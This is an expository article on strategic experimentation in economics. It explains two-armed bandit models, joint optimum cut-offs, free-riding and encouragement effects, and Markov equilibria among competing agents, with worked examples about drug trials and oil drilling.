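# Strategic experimentation: how competing agents learn from each other's risky trials

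## The problem, and how long one agent or a united group should keep trying

Strategic experimentation, a topic in game theory and economics, concerns groups whose members each decide whether to try something of unknown quality and can all learn from any one member's results. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, give the example of health authorities in several jurisdictions. An established drug cures a disease with a known probability. A new drug is either much more effective or little better than a placebo, and each authority must decide what fraction of its patients should get it. If results circulate freely, doctors everywhere can learn from a success or a run of failures in one place. Their second example is a group of oil companies near an undrilled site, which may hold more oil than the old fields or none. Once one company strikes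 oil there, all of them will want to drill. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, add the examples of research joint ventures, shoppers trying a new product and academics who share a research agenda.

In all these cases, the member who tries bears the cost and everyone gets the information, so each has a reason to let the others go first. To judge whether a group tries too little (or, in some circumstances, too much), economists usually compare it with the joint optimum, which is what the members would do if they acted as one to maximise their total payoff. The joint optimum is easiest to work out by starting with a single agent.

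### One agent and two options

At every moment the agent chooses between a safe option, whose payoff it knows, and a risky option, which is either good or bad. Economists call this a two-armed bandit problem because it resembles a gambler's choice between two levers, and "one-armed bandit" is an old name for a slot machine. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) brought the problem into economics. Its agent is a seller who does not know the demand for its product and can learn about it only by charging different prices and observing the results. One of the paper's findings, which will recur below, is that a seller who follows the best possible policy may still never learn the true demand.

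In Example A, a small numerical case, the safe option yields $s = 1$ per unit of time. If the risky option is good, successes arrive at random, on average one per unit of time (the success rate, $\lambda = 1$), and each is worth 2 on average, so a good risky option yields $g = 2$ per unit of time. A bad one yields nothing. The agent values a payoff less the later it comes, at a discount rate $r = 1$. If the unit of time is a decade, the discount rate is about 10% a year, and a good drug programme or oil site takes ten years on average to produce its first success. The decision about when to stop depends on these two rates only through their ratio, $m = r/\lambda$, which is 1 here.

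The agent does not know whether the risky option is good. It holds a belief $p$, the probability that the option is good, and updates it by Bayes' rule as results come in. A bad option never succeeds, so a single success, called a breakthrough, proves the option good and raises $p$ to 1. News that settles the question at once like this is called conclusive. A failure is weaker evidence, because a good option can also fail.

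The revision is simplest to follow when trials come one at a time, as in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025). Suppose a good option succeeds in half its trials, a bad one always fails, and the agent starts at $p = 1/2$. Before the trial, the chance that the option is good and fails is $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$, and the chance that it is bad and fails is $1/2$. After a failure the belief is therefore $\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/2} = 1/3$. A second failure takes it to $1/5$. Each failure halves the odds that the option is good, from 1:1 to 1:2 to 1:4.

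In Example A time runs continuously, and the odds shrink smoothly instead of in steps. If $K$ agents are using the risky option at once and none of them has a success, the belief falls at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -K\lambda\, p(1-p),$$

which amounts to the odds $p/(1-p)$ shrinking by the factor $e^{-K\lambda t}$ over a time $t$. Two agents trying without success become pessimistic twice as fast as one.

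### Why try something that looks worse today?

The risky option pays $gp$ on average and the safe one pays $s$, so an agent that cared only about the present would use the risky option whenever $p$ is above $s/g$. The belief $s/g$ is called the myopic cut-off, and it is $1/2$ in Example A.

A patient agent should go on for longer, because a trial produces information as well as a payoff. When $p = 0.4$, the risky option pays 0.8 per decade on average and the safe one pays 1, so trying the risky option gives up an average of 0.2 per decade. But a success would let the agent use a good option forever, and if no success comes, it can go back to the safe one. In their survey of the field, *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) call this the option value of learning.

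How much is it worth? Suppose the agent is about to give up and considers one last trial, lasting a very short time.

The cost, per unit of time, is the payoff it forgoes, $s - gp$.

The trial brings a gain only if it succeeds, because after a failure the agent stops and collects $s$, as it would have done without the trial. Only a good option produces successes, so they arrive at rate $\lambda p$. A success raises the agent's payoff from $s$ to $g$ permanently, which is worth $(g-s)/r$ today when the agent discounts at rate $r$. The gain is therefore $\lambda p (g-s)/r$, or $p(g-s)/m$.

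At $p = 0.4$, the gain of 0.4 exceeds the cost of 0.2, so the agent should try. At $p = 0.3$, the gain of 0.3 is less than the cost of 0.4, so it should stop. The gain and cost are equal at $p = 1/3$, which is the lone agent's cut-off.

With this kind of news, it is enough to consider a single last trial, because a trial that isn't worth making by itself isn't worth making as the first of several either. Failures only lower the belief, and at a lower belief the agent gives up more by trying and stands to gain less. Every later trial would therefore be a worse bet than the one the agent has just turned down.

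Suppose an agent starts at $p = 1/2$, where the two options look equally attractive today, and keeps trying the risky option until $p$ falls to $1/3$. Without a success, the odds that the option is good take $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ of a decade, or about seven years, to fall from 1:1 to 1:2. If the option is bad, the agent earns nothing for seven years and 1 per decade afterwards, which after discounting is worth the same as a steady 0.5. If the option is good, the agent earns 2 per decade throughout, unless it has no success in the seven years and gives up. Allowing for that possibility, a good option is worth the same as a steady 1.75. The average of the two cases is 1.125, an eighth more than the agent would get by always taking the safe option.

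The policy also goes wrong fairly often. A good option has an even chance of producing no success in those seven years, in which case the agent abandons it permanently. Like Rothschild's seller, the agent can end up with the wrong choice without any error of reasoning, because finding out for certain was not worth the further trials it would have required.

### The joint optimum

Now suppose there are $N$ agents, each with its own safe and risky option. The risky options are either all good or all bad, successes come to different agents independently, and every agent sees all the others' choices and results. What should the group do to maximize its total payoff?

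The last-trial argument carries over with one change. When one agent makes the trial, the cost to the group is still $s - gp$, because only that agent gives up its safe payoff. But if the trial succeeds, all $N$ agents switch to an option they now know to be good, and the gain is $N$ times as large. The group should stop where

$$s - gp = \frac{N p\,(g-s)}{m}.$$

Multiplying by $m$ and collecting the terms in $p$ gives $ms = p\,[mg + N(g-s)]$. Since $mg$ is the same as $m(g-s) + ms$, the cut-off is

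$$p^*_N = \frac{ms}{(m+N)(g-s) + ms}.$$

Keller and colleagues derive this formula by dynamic programming. They write down the value of the group's best plan at each belief and require that value to meet the safe payoff without a kink at the stopping point. In Example A the formula reduces to $1/(N+2)$, which is $1/3$ for one agent, $1/4$ for two and $1/6$ for four.

A larger group should persist longer because one agent's use of a discovery leaves it available to the others. One authority's drug trial places the same burden on its patients whether it has three neighbours or thirty, while the benefit of a success grows with every neighbour who can then prescribe the drug. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, explain this in terms of averages, since the agents share the cost of each experiment but each gets all the information it produces. The $N$ in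 the stopping condition therefore counts the agents who could use a discovery, not those able to run trials. If only one of four oil companies owned a suitable rig, the four together would still want it to drill until the belief fell to $1/6$.

The formula depends on $m$ and $N$ only through $m/N$, so a united group of four behaves like a single, very patient agent with a quarter of the discount rate. Renault and colleagues find the same thing in their step-by-step version, where two agents take turns. Their joint problem is the same as that of one agent who moves twice as often and so discounts less between moves.

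An agent with no patience ($m$ very large) stops at the myopic cut-off $s/g$. A better safe option makes trying less attractive. If the established drug were worth 1.5 instead of 1, a lone agent would stop at $3/5$ and a pair at $1/2$.

There is also the question of how fast to go. Keller and colleagues separate the amount of experimentation, which is the total time that agents spend on the risky option before stopping, from its intensity, which is how many of them are using it at a given moment. If no success comes, the amount depends only on where the belief starts and where the group stops. Ten agent-years of failure are equally discouraging whether one agent spends ten years or ten agents spend one. Since waiting saves nothing and delays any discovery, the best plan is all or nothing: every agent uses the risky option while the belief is above the cut-off, and none does below it. (Here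 the model is kinder than medicine, where patients need time to respond and ten parallel one-year trials may teach less than one long one.)

For Example A with a starting belief of $1/2$, their formulas give the following.

| Agents acting as one | Belief at which they stop | Agent-years of trying before they stop | Calendar years | Chance of abandoning a good option | Value per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
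| 1 | 1/3 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1/2 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 1/3 | 1.192 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 16.1 | 4.0 | 1/5 | 1.267 |

The larger group tries more in total, finishes sooner, makes fewer mistakes and leaves each member better off. If the agents knew the truth from the start, each could expect a payoff of 1.5, so even four agents acting as a united group gain only about half as much over the safe payoff as they would with full knowledge.

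A united group keeps trying after a lone agent would stop, even when a single success doesn't prove that the risky option is good. Hörner and colleagues work out a case with five agents in which results are noisy and a bad option sometimes succeeds. In that case, a lone agent stops when its belief that the option is good falls to about 0.45, and the united group stops at about 0.27.

### When each agent decides for itself

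Health authorities and oil companies don't usually maximise their combined payoff. To predict what they will do, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of plans such that no agent could do better by changing its own plan while the others keep to theirs. Most of this literature uses Markov equilibria, a narrower kind in which each agent's action depends only on the current belief and not on who did what in the past. This restriction makes the problem tractable, but it also affects what agents can achieve. Hörner and colleagues show that when results come in gradually, agents who can punish one another, by all giving up on the risky option after one of them shirks, can reach the joint optimum in equilibrium.

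In Example A with two agents and a belief of 0.3, a further trial costs the agent who makes it 0.4 per decade. The chance of success is worth 0.3 to that agent and another 0.3 to its neighbour. Their joint gain of 0.6 exceeds the cost, so they ought to carry on, but neither would do so for its own benefit alone. Even at beliefs somewhat above $1/3$, where each would be willing to try if it were alone, an agent has less reason to try while its neighbour is trying. This is the free-rider effect: an agent experiments less because it learns from others' current trials at no cost. It can make a group experiment too slowly and stop too early. Keller and colleagues prove that in their model no Markov equilibrium reaches the joint optimum. Near the group's cut-off, an agent's own benefit from making one more trial is only $1/N$ of the trial's cost.

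*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) began the study of many agents, using a model in which they watch noisy results accumulate gradually. It described information as a public good, since every agent can learn from a result whoever paid for it, and this leads agents to free-ride. More surprisingly, it also found an encouragement effect that pushes against free-riding. An agent experiments more because its results may bring others to experiment later. For example, an oil company's neighbours may have lost interest in a site. If the company drills one more well and the rock looks promising, the neighbours may return, and the company can then learn from their wells without paying for them. That prospect can make the extra well worth drilling when it would not have been if the company were alone.

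Keller and Rady name two conditions for the effect. The pioneer's trial must make others more likely to return to the risky option, and what they then do must benefit the pioneer. Example A fails the second condition because only a success could bring the neighbours back, and after a success there is nothing left to learn.

### What to ask about a case

Example A is about as simple as such a situation can be. Real situations may differ from it in ways that change the answer or sometimes reverse it. An analyst can consider these differences in order.

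1. What news does a trial yield? In Example A the only possible surprise is a success. While nothing happens the agents grow gloomier, and in the end they stop. With a product whose hidden defect would show itself in a sudden costly failure, a quiet year is reassuring, and agents who have begun will carry on until something breaks. Hörner and Skrzypacz treat this as the main dividing line between models, because the incentives to free-ride and to encourage work out differently on the two sides. News may also be gradual, or leave doubt.

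2. Who sees it? The health authorities publish their results. Shoppers see what other people buy and seldom learn whether they liked it, while co-authors see one another's output and not the hours that went into it. An agent who can observe only its neighbour's choices has to guess at the results behind them, and the neighbour may know that it is guessing.

3. Who gains from a success? So far a discovery by one agent has been worth as much to the others as to its maker, and has cost nobody anything. In a patent race the winner shuts the others out. Each firm then has a reason to hurry, which pulls against the temptation to wait.

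4. Who is hurt by a failure? The price of a failed trial in Example A is the safe payoff that the experimenter gives up, and the experimenter bears all of it. An oil well that blows out can ruin a coastline belonging to people who had no say in the drilling and no share in the field. If the damage falls on the other companies, the joint optimum already counts it, though the company deciding whether to drill does not. If it falls on outsiders, even companies acting in perfect unity may drill too much.

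## When one success settles the question

Keller and colleagues assume, as Example A does, that a single success is conclusive. This keeps the model simple enough for them to work out exactly what self-interested agents will do. With one odd exception, a group of any size makes no more trials in total than a single agent would make alone, and it may take much longer to make them.

### What a trial is worth to the agent who makes it

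Until the first success, the belief falls at the rate $K\lambda p(1-p)$, as before, but $K$ no longer has to be a whole number. A health authority that gives the new drug to 14% of its patients adds 0.14 to $K$.

Write $u(p)$ for the payoff an agent expects when the belief is $p$, counting everything that will happen later and expressed as a steady amount per decade. A short spell of trying changes this payoff in one of two ways. A success, which arrives at rate $\lambda p$, lifts it from $u(p)$ to $g$. If no success comes, the belief slips a little and the payoff slips with it, at a rate that depends on the slope $u'(p)$. Adding the two effects and dividing by the discount rate gives the learning benefit of a trial:

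$$b(p,u) = \frac{\lambda p\,[\,g - u(p) - (1-p)\,u'(p)\,]}{r}.$$

The cost is the payoff forgone today, $c(p) = s - gp$.

An agent receives $b$ from every trial, whoever makes it, but pays $c$ only for its own. If the other agents are making $K_o$ trials between them and the agent commits a share $k$ of its own resources, then

$$u(p) = s + K_o\, b(p,u) + k\,[\,b(p,u) - c(p)\,].$$

It should therefore put all its resources into the risky option if $b$ exceeds $c$, and none if $b$ is less than $c$. If the two are equal, every split is equally good.

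Take a belief of 0.4 in Example A, where a trial costs 0.2. A lone agent expects a payoff of 1.025 at this point. The chance of a success is worth 0.39 to it and the slipping belief takes away 0.165, which leaves a benefit of 0.225, so it keeps trying. (The last-trial calculation gave a gain of 0.4 at the same belief, because it assumed that the agent would otherwise give up. An agent that means to carry on has other chances of a success, so any one trial matters less.)

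Now suppose the agent has a neighbour who will go on trying alone until the belief reaches $1/3$. If the agent only watches, its payoff is 1.0875, of which 1 is the safe payoff and 0.0875 is the value of the neighbour's trials. A trial of its own would bring another 0.0875 but cost 0.2, so the agent only watches.

In this example, an agent who sits back while one neighbour tries gets $s + b$, so $b$ exceeds $c$ exactly when the agent's payoff exceeds $s + c(p)$. With $K_o$ others trying, the agent joins in only if its payoff is above $s + K_o\,c(p)$. This threshold rises with the number of neighbours trying. For two agents in Example A, the threshold is $2 - 2p$, which is 1.2 at a belief of 0.4 and falls to 1 at a belief of $1/2$.

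The threshold also shows why no Markov equilibrium can match the joint optimum. A united pair would both keep trying until the belief fell to $1/4$, and the payoff of each would fall towards 1 as the belief approached that point. But the joining threshold there is 1.5. Two agents who had agreed on the joint plan would be tempted to break it much sooner, because each would gain from a short rest while the other kept trying once the belief dropped below about 0.44. The general proof uses the same argument. No equilibrium can give the agents more on average than the joint optimum, and close to the group's cut-off even the joint optimum gives them too little to make them all join in.

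### Two agents who behave alike

Suppose both agents act the same way at every belief about the risky option. If they are optimistic enough, both experiment as much as they can, and if they are pessimistic enough, neither does. At beliefs in between, each would rather stop if the other were experimenting fully, and experiment if the other had stopped. They can therefore act alike only if each experiments just enough to leave the other indifferent between experimenting and stopping.

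Indifference means that $b$ equals $c$, which is an equation linking the payoff to its own slope. In Example A, the solution that starts from the safe payoff at a belief of $1/3$ is

$$W(p) = 3p - (1-p)\ln\frac{2p}{1-p}.$$

An indifferent agent earns the safe payoff plus whatever it learns from the others, or $s + (N-1)\,k\,c(p)$. Setting this equal to $W(p)$ gives the share of resources that each agent commits:

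$$k(p) = \frac{W(p) - s}{(N-1)\,c(p)}.$$

With two agents, $k$ reaches 1 at a belief of 0.456, and above that both commit all their resources. Below it they cut back quickly, with each committing 79% at a belief of 0.45, 28% at 0.42, 14% at 0.40 and less than 2% at 0.36.

Both agents have stopped by $1/3$, the point where a lone agent would stop. They could not have stopped for good any earlier, because each would have been in a lone agent's position and started again.

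This cutting back greatly slows learning. At a belief of 0.4, a lone agent would experiment at full effort, while the two agents together do only about a quarter as much. If they start at $1/2$ and have no success, their belief takes 4.5 years to fall to 0.40, compared with 4.1 years for the lone agent. It then takes another nineteen years to reach 0.36 and about twenty-two more to reach 0.35, which the lone agent reaches a little over six years after starting. Their belief never reaches $1/3$, because near that point their effort shrinks with the square of the remaining distance.

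An agent still does better with a neighbour than alone. Starting from $1/2$, each agent's equilibrium payoff is 1.147, compared with 1.125 for an agent alone and 1.192 for each member of a united pair. The equilibrium gain over working alone is about a third of the gain from uniting.

### More agents, but no more trials

For a group that starts at a belief $p_0$, has no success and stops at a belief $p_c$, the amount of experimentation is

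$$A = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\ln\frac{1-p_c}{p_c} - \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right].$$

In this equilibrium, $p_c$ is $1/3$ whatever the number of agents, so from a starting belief of $1/2$, total experimentation is always $10 \ln 2 \approx 6.9$ agent-years. The group therefore misses a good option with probability $e^{-\lambda A} = 1/2$, compared with $1/3$ for a united pair and $1/5$ for a united group of four.

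Adding agents can even slow experimentation. Four agents start cutting back at a belief of 0.480, sooner than two would. At a belief of 0.4, each of the four commits less than 5% of its resources, and their combined effort is a third smaller than that of two agents. At the start, each of the four has an expected payoff of 1.152, hardly more than the 1.147 with two agents. If the four cooperated, each would expect 1.267.

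The loss is greatest for options that look unpromising from the start. No authority will start testing a drug that has a 30% chance of being good, however many neighbours could use the result. But thirty authorities acting jointly would keep testing until the chance fell to about 3%.

The encouragement effect gives the pioneer no extra reason to test such a drug, so it faces the same choice as an agent with no neighbours. A success would bring the neighbours in too late to teach the pioneer anything. A failure would lower the belief even further below the range in which the neighbours would test. Hörner and Skrzypacz stress this second point: with good news, the pioneer's periods without a success discourage others from testing.

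### Taking turns

The two agents can behave differently. Call them North and South, and suppose that each always puts all its resources into one option or the other. Keller and colleagues find the possible equilibria by working backwards.

One of the two must make the last trial. Suppose it is North, which keeps trying until the belief falls to $1/3$, just as it would alone. South rests and learns from North's trials, so South has the higher payoff at beliefs just above $1/3$. South's payoff is higher at earlier, more hopeful beliefs, and it meets the joining threshold at a belief of 0.436. Above this point South would rather try than rest, whatever North does. North's payoff there is 1.055, below the threshold of 1.127, so North would rather rest while South tries. North's payoff reaches the threshold at a belief of 0.458, above which both try.

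If they start at $1/2$ and have no success, both try for ten months. South works alone for the next ten months, and North works alone for the four years and four months after that. Then they give up.

North stops trying at 0.458 and starts again at 0.436, when the option looks worse. Some such swap is unavoidable. Keller and colleagues prove that no Markov equilibrium has all the agents following a simple cut-off, which is the rule a lone agent follows and the one economists had expected here. The agent with the lowest cut-off would keep trying after the others had stopped, while they still learned from its results, so it would have the lowest payoff. It would then want to pause at some more hopeful belief, when the others were still willing to work.

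This argument depends on the agents being nearly identical. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) let one oil company drill more effectively than the other. If the gap is wide enough, there is an equilibrium in which both companies use simple cut-offs. In their Example A, the gap is wide enough once one company's success rate is about 5% below the other's. The better driller carries on alone to the end, and has little reason to rest earlier because its neighbour's drilling is a poor substitute for its own. Whenever such an equilibrium exists, it has the highest total payoff of any Markov equilibrium. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) reach a similar result for agents whose safe payoffs differ. The agent with the better safe option experiments less, which they suggest may help explain why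 so many innovations come from start-ups.

The table compares how well North and South do under turn-taking and under the other arrangements. All start from a belief of $1/2$, and the time columns assume that no success comes.

| Arrangement | Years until belief falls to 0.4 | Years until trying stops | Chance of missing a good option | Payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 4.1 | 6.9 | 1/2 | 1.125 |
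| Two agents behaving alike | 4.5 | never quite stops | 1/2 | 1.147 |
| North and South taking turns | 3.2 | 6.1 | 1/2 | North 1.143, South 1.190 |
| Two agents acting as one | 2.0 | 5.5 | 1/3 | 1.192 |

Turn-taking produces no more information than the symmetric equilibrium, but produces it sooner, because one agent is always experimenting at full intensity until experimentation stops. The average payoff rises from 1.147 to 1.167, nearly two thirds of the way from a lone agent's payoff to the joint optimum. Keller and colleagues prove more generally that an equilibrium with a finite number of swaps has a higher average payoff than the symmetric equilibrium at any belief between the lone agent's cut-off and the point where agents in the symmetric equilibrium would begin to cut back.

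North, though, gets slightly less than it would if the two behaved alike. More frequent swaps would spread the work more evenly and let both agents keep trying down to a somewhat lower belief, so the total would rise a little. In Example A, equal sharing can achieve an average of at most about 1.168. Which agent does the work therefore makes very little difference to the total, as long as one of them is doing it, and the case for sharing it equally is mostly about fairness. Even frequent swaps can't make everyone better off at every belief. As Keller and Rady point out, just above $1/3$ the agent on the final stint bears the whole cost and has no rest afterward.

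With more than two agents, all of them try at first, then all but one, and so on down to a single agent, who stops at $1/3$. Which agents are trying may change along the way.

### Swapping without end

In these equilibria the group stops at $1/3$ because some agent must be the last to experiment, and that agent has no reason to experiment more than it would alone. Could the agents avoid having a last experimenter?

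At a belief of 0.3, neither agent would make a trial for its own benefit alone, but in theory the two can keep experimenting by taking turns. If South will follow North's trial with an equal one, North gives up 0.4 and gets information worth about 0.6. South will do its part if North will then take another turn. Keller and colleagues show that two agents can continue this way down to any belief above the joint cut-off of $1/4$, provided that their turns become shorter and shorter, with infinitely many of them fitting into a finite time.

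If they are to stop at a belief of $2/7$, or about 0.286, the equations imply that each stint near the end is about half as long as the one before. The last year of trying would consist of stints of six months, three months, six weeks and so on, with no last stint. Similar schemes appear in models of joint projects, where partners pay in ever smaller instalments so that no one has to make the last payment.

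This works without threats because South begins its stint only when the belief has fallen to a certain point. If North slacks, the belief stays where it is, South doesn't begin, and North has to wait for its free ride. While North is working, its payoff may even rise as the belief falls, since each failure brings its free ride closer. Keller and Rady call this the anticipation effect.

Stopping at $2/7$ instead of $1/3$ would cut the chance of missing a good option from $1/2$ to $2/5$. As the stopping point approaches $1/4$, the chance approaches $1/3$, its value at the joint optimum. The agents would still be too slow, because only one works at a time in this range, whereas both would work if they acted jointly.

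The objection is that no real agent can swap roles infinitely often. Even very frequent swapping doesn't give nearly the same result. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2014), in *Strongly Symmetric Equilibria in Bandit Games*, report that these equilibria have no counterpart in a model where agents act at fixed intervals, however short. In their later paper, Hörner and colleagues call them "continuous-time quirks".

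Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2012), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, show that when two agents choose in successive rounds and see each other's results, the total number of failed trials before they give up is within one of the number that a lone agent would make. This holds in any Nash equilibrium, a much wider class than the Markov equilibria. Neither agent will try once the belief is below the joint cut-off, since at least one of them would then do better by always playing safe. Each failure lowers the belief, so only a limited number of failed trials can come before that point, and one of them has to be the last. The agent who makes it knows that nobody will try again if it fails, so it faces the same trade-off as a lone agent and won't go ahead below the lone agent's cut-off.

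The timing of the trials remains open. Just above the cut-off, the two agents may enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to make the final trial, and whole rounds can go by with nobody trying. This resembles the slow pace of experimentation in the symmetric equilibrium, but in discrete rounds.

Talking doesn't help either when results are already public. In the published version of their paper, Heidhues and colleagues (2015) find that the agents stop at the lone agent's threshold even if a mediator helps them coordinate. Punishments can't push them past it, because after a success everyone will use the good option regardless of what anyone did before. The infinite-switching equilibria are therefore best treated as a curiosity. If agents review their plans every year, or even every day, we should expect a group to stop its trials at about the same threshold as a lone agent.

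### How an observer can recognise this case

One success settles the question if nobody would want to see a second. When a company strikes oil at an undrilled site, its rivals may need no more evidence that the site is worth drilling. But a single recovery after a new drug seldom settles much, since some patients recover anyway. Keller and colleagues assume that a bad drug never works, which they describe as a limiting case. This approximation is reasonable for a disease that almost nobody survives untreated, but poor for a drug meant to raise the cure rate from 60% to 70%.

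If one success would settle the question, periods without one should be discouraging, and the group's total effort should only fall until a success arrives. A single company may still stop and start again, as North does. If a well finds no oil but rivals return because its rock looks promising, then partial results are also informative, and the encouragement effect may be at work.

The clearest sign of free-riding comes from comparing groups of different sizes. Giving up isn't evidence of it, because companies acting as a united group would also give up eventually. But a united group of eight companies would drill more dry wells before giving up than a united group of two. If each company is looking after itself, the total should be about the same in both groups, so each of the eight will have drilled about a quarter as many as each of the two. The comparison has to be between sites that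 looked equally promising at the start, since a more promising site would attract more companies and also justify more dry wells.

The pace of work can also reveal free-riding. A cooperating group would work at full speed and then stop abruptly. Long lulls before the group has given up, or one company drilling while the others wait, suggest that members are leaving the work to one another.

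## When results come gradually or leave doubt

A single cure rarely shows that a drug works, and most new products earn only a little more or less than the old ones each month. The game that Bolton and Harris introduced has only this gradual kind of evidence. Its risky option pays out continuously at an average rate that is either high or low, but random variation obscures which. An agent using it gets inconclusive good or bad news at every moment.

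### Learning from a noisy payoff

The model represents the variation as Brownian motion, a continuous random path. The path's change over any period follows a bell curve, does not depend on earlier changes, and has a variance proportional to the length of the period.

Let $a_1$ be the average payoff of a good option over one unit of time, $a_0$ that of a bad one, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the payoff over the same period. To stay close to Example A, take $a_1 = 2$, $a_0 = 0$, $s = 1$ and $r = 1$, with a decade as the unit of time, and let $\sigma = 2$. If one agent uses the option for a decade, a good one pays 2 on average and a bad one 0, but either total can easily be off by 2. About one bad option in six will pay more than 2.

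If the agents have collected a total of $X$ from $T$ agent-decades of trying, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the option is good by

$$\exp\left[\frac{a_1-a_0}{\sigma^2}\left(X-\frac{a_0+a_1}{2}\,T\right)\right].$$

The belief rises from $1/2$ to 0.62 if the first decade pays 2, and falls to 0.38 if it pays nothing. It stays at $1/2$ if the payoff is 1, which is halfway between the two averages.

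The learning benefit of a trial also takes a new form:

$$b(p,u)=\frac{(a_1-a_0)^2}{2r\sigma^2}\;p^2(1-p)^2\,u''(p).$$

The slope of the payoff function drops out because the belief is as likely to rise as to fall, leaving only the curvature, $u''$. A trial is valuable because the agent can switch to the safe option if the belief falls, so a rise adds more to the agent's payoff than an equal fall takes away.

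Hörner and colleagues give the joint optimum in a form that covers both this game and Example A. The group should stop at

$$p^*_N=\frac{m_N(s-a_0)}{(m_N+1)(a_1-s)+m_N(s-a_0)},$$

where $m_N$ is the positive solution of

$$m_N(m_N+1)=\frac{2r\sigma^2}{N(a_1-a_0)^2}.$$

(In Example A, $m_N$ is $m/N$.) With the numbers above, the cut-off is 0.333 for one agent, 0.276 for two and 0.211 for four. A lone agent stops where it did in Example A, but a larger group stops sooner than it did there. More noise makes trying less worthwhile. If $\sigma$ were 4, a lone agent would stop at 0.41, and with enough noise it could do no better than follow the myopic cut-off of $1/2$.

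### How a trial can bring the others back

Suppose South ignores its neighbour and follows the lone agent's rule, trying the risky option above $1/3$ and avoiding it below. What should North do?

When the belief is a little above $1/3$, South experiments and North does best to just watch. When it is a little below, South has stopped. A lone agent would stop too, but North has an added reason to continue, because good payoffs could raise the belief back above $1/3$. South would then start again, and North could learn from South's results without experimenting itself. In the numerical example, this prospect keeps North experimenting alone until the belief has fallen to 0.288.

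North's best plan is therefore to try at beliefs above 0.443, rest between 0.443 and $1/3$, try again between $1/3$ and 0.288, and then stop. North pauses because of the free-rider effect and resumes because of the encouragement effect. Another agent's current trials are a substitute for one's own because they supply the same information without any effort of one's own, while its future trials are a complement because working today can bring them forward.

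In Example A, only a conclusive success could bring South back, so there was no second spell. Here North needs only a run of fairly good results, which is quite likely and leaves plenty still to learn.

The plan is not an equilibrium, though, because South would want to rest somewhat earlier and let North do the work if it knew North would carry on below $1/3$.

### When the agents behave alike

Bolton and Harris look for an equilibrium in which all agents act in the same way. As in the conclusive-success game, the learning benefit $b$ must equal the cost $c$ at intermediate beliefs, and this condition now fixes the curvature of the payoff. In the example, the payoff over this range is

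$$W(p)=1+\frac{2(p-\tilde p)}{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}-2\ln\frac{p\,(1-\tilde p)}{(1-p)\,\tilde p},$$

where $\tilde p$ is the belief at which trying stops. At the upper end of the range, this curve has to join smoothly with the payoff from everyone trying at full effort. For two agents, that puts $\tilde p$ at 0.317 and the start of full effort at 0.452.

The stopping point must lie below $1/3$ but above the joint cut-off of 0.276. At $1/3$, a lone agent is indifferent about running one more trial. An agent with a neighbour gives up the same payoff by trying, but it gains more from a good result because the neighbour will share the work at higher beliefs, so it would continue. It would stop before reaching 0.276 because its own benefit from a trial there is only half the payoff it gives up.

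The table compares this equilibrium with the joint optimum, starting from a belief of $1/2$.

| Agents | Joint cut-off | Equilibrium stopping point | Chance of giving up a good option: joint | Same: equilibrium | Payoff per agent: joint | Same: equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 50% | 50% | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 0.276 | 0.317 | 38% | 46% | 1.170 | 1.157 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.309 | 27% | 45% | 1.226 | 1.179 |

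Free-riding is clearly the stronger effect. Both effects grow with the size of the group, but going from two agents to four lowers the joint cut-off by 0.065 and the equilibrium cut-off by less than 0.01. In Hörner and colleagues' five-agent example, a lone agent stops at 0.45, a united group at 0.27, and agents in equilibrium at 0.40.

The extra persistence also involves little experimentation. At a belief of 0.4, each of the two agents commits about 21% of its resources, so together they do less than half of what a lone agent would do. When the belief falls to $1/3$, where a lone agent would stop, each commits less than 1%. The pair continues past this point, but so slowly that its belief does not reach 0.317 in finite time.

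Even so, these agents lose less by acting in their own interest than the agents in Example A do. Acting separately, the pair gets about 70% of the gain it would get from uniting, compared with a third there, and the group of four gets about half, compared with a fifth. This is partly because uniting is worth less when each result gives so little information.

### What remains unproved about unequal shares

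Taking turns raised the average payoff in the conclusive-success game and might be expected to do so here, but nobody seems to have proved it. In their 2016 survey, Hörner and Skrzypacz wrote that it was unknown whether Bolton and Harris's original game has any Markov equilibrium in which the agents behave differently from one another. The results above therefore describe one equilibrium and leave open whether a group that divided the work unevenly would stop earlier or later.

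In their 2000 chapter *Strategic experimentation: The undiscounted case*, Bolton and Harris study agents who do not discount the future. They assume that each agent minimises its total shortfall from what it would earn if it knew the truth. The agents also receive a little free background information, so that everybody eventually learns the truth and the shortfall stays finite. This lets Bolton and Harris find every Markov equilibrium, both symmetric and asymmetric. But the encouragement effect disappears without discounting, because an agent's best choice depends on how much the others are experimenting now and not on what they will do later.

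Keller and Rady (2019), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, show how little the kind of news matters to such patient agents. If the agents behave alike, then at intermediate beliefs each commits the share

$$k(p)=\frac{1}{N-1}\left[\frac{f(p)-s}{c(p)}-k_0\right],$$

where $f(p)$ is the payoff an agent would expect if it were about to learn the truth and $k_0$ is the amount of background information. Nothing in the formula refers to noise or success rates, and it holds for steady news, sudden news and mixtures of the two. With the payoffs of the example and almost no background information, each of two agents commits a third of its resources at a belief of 0.2 and all of them from $1/3$ upward. Differences between kinds of news thus matter to agents' effort because agents are impatient.

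### Successes that prove little

News can also be sudden and still leave doubt. A research team may have an early success on a line of work that later comes to nothing. Keller and Rady model this in their 2010 paper by letting bad options succeed too, but less often than good ones. If good options succeed at rate $\lambda_1$ and bad ones at rate $\lambda_0$, a success multiplies the odds that the option is good by $\lambda_1/\lambda_0$. Between successes the odds shrink, as in Example A, but at a rate set by the difference $\lambda_1 - \lambda_0$.

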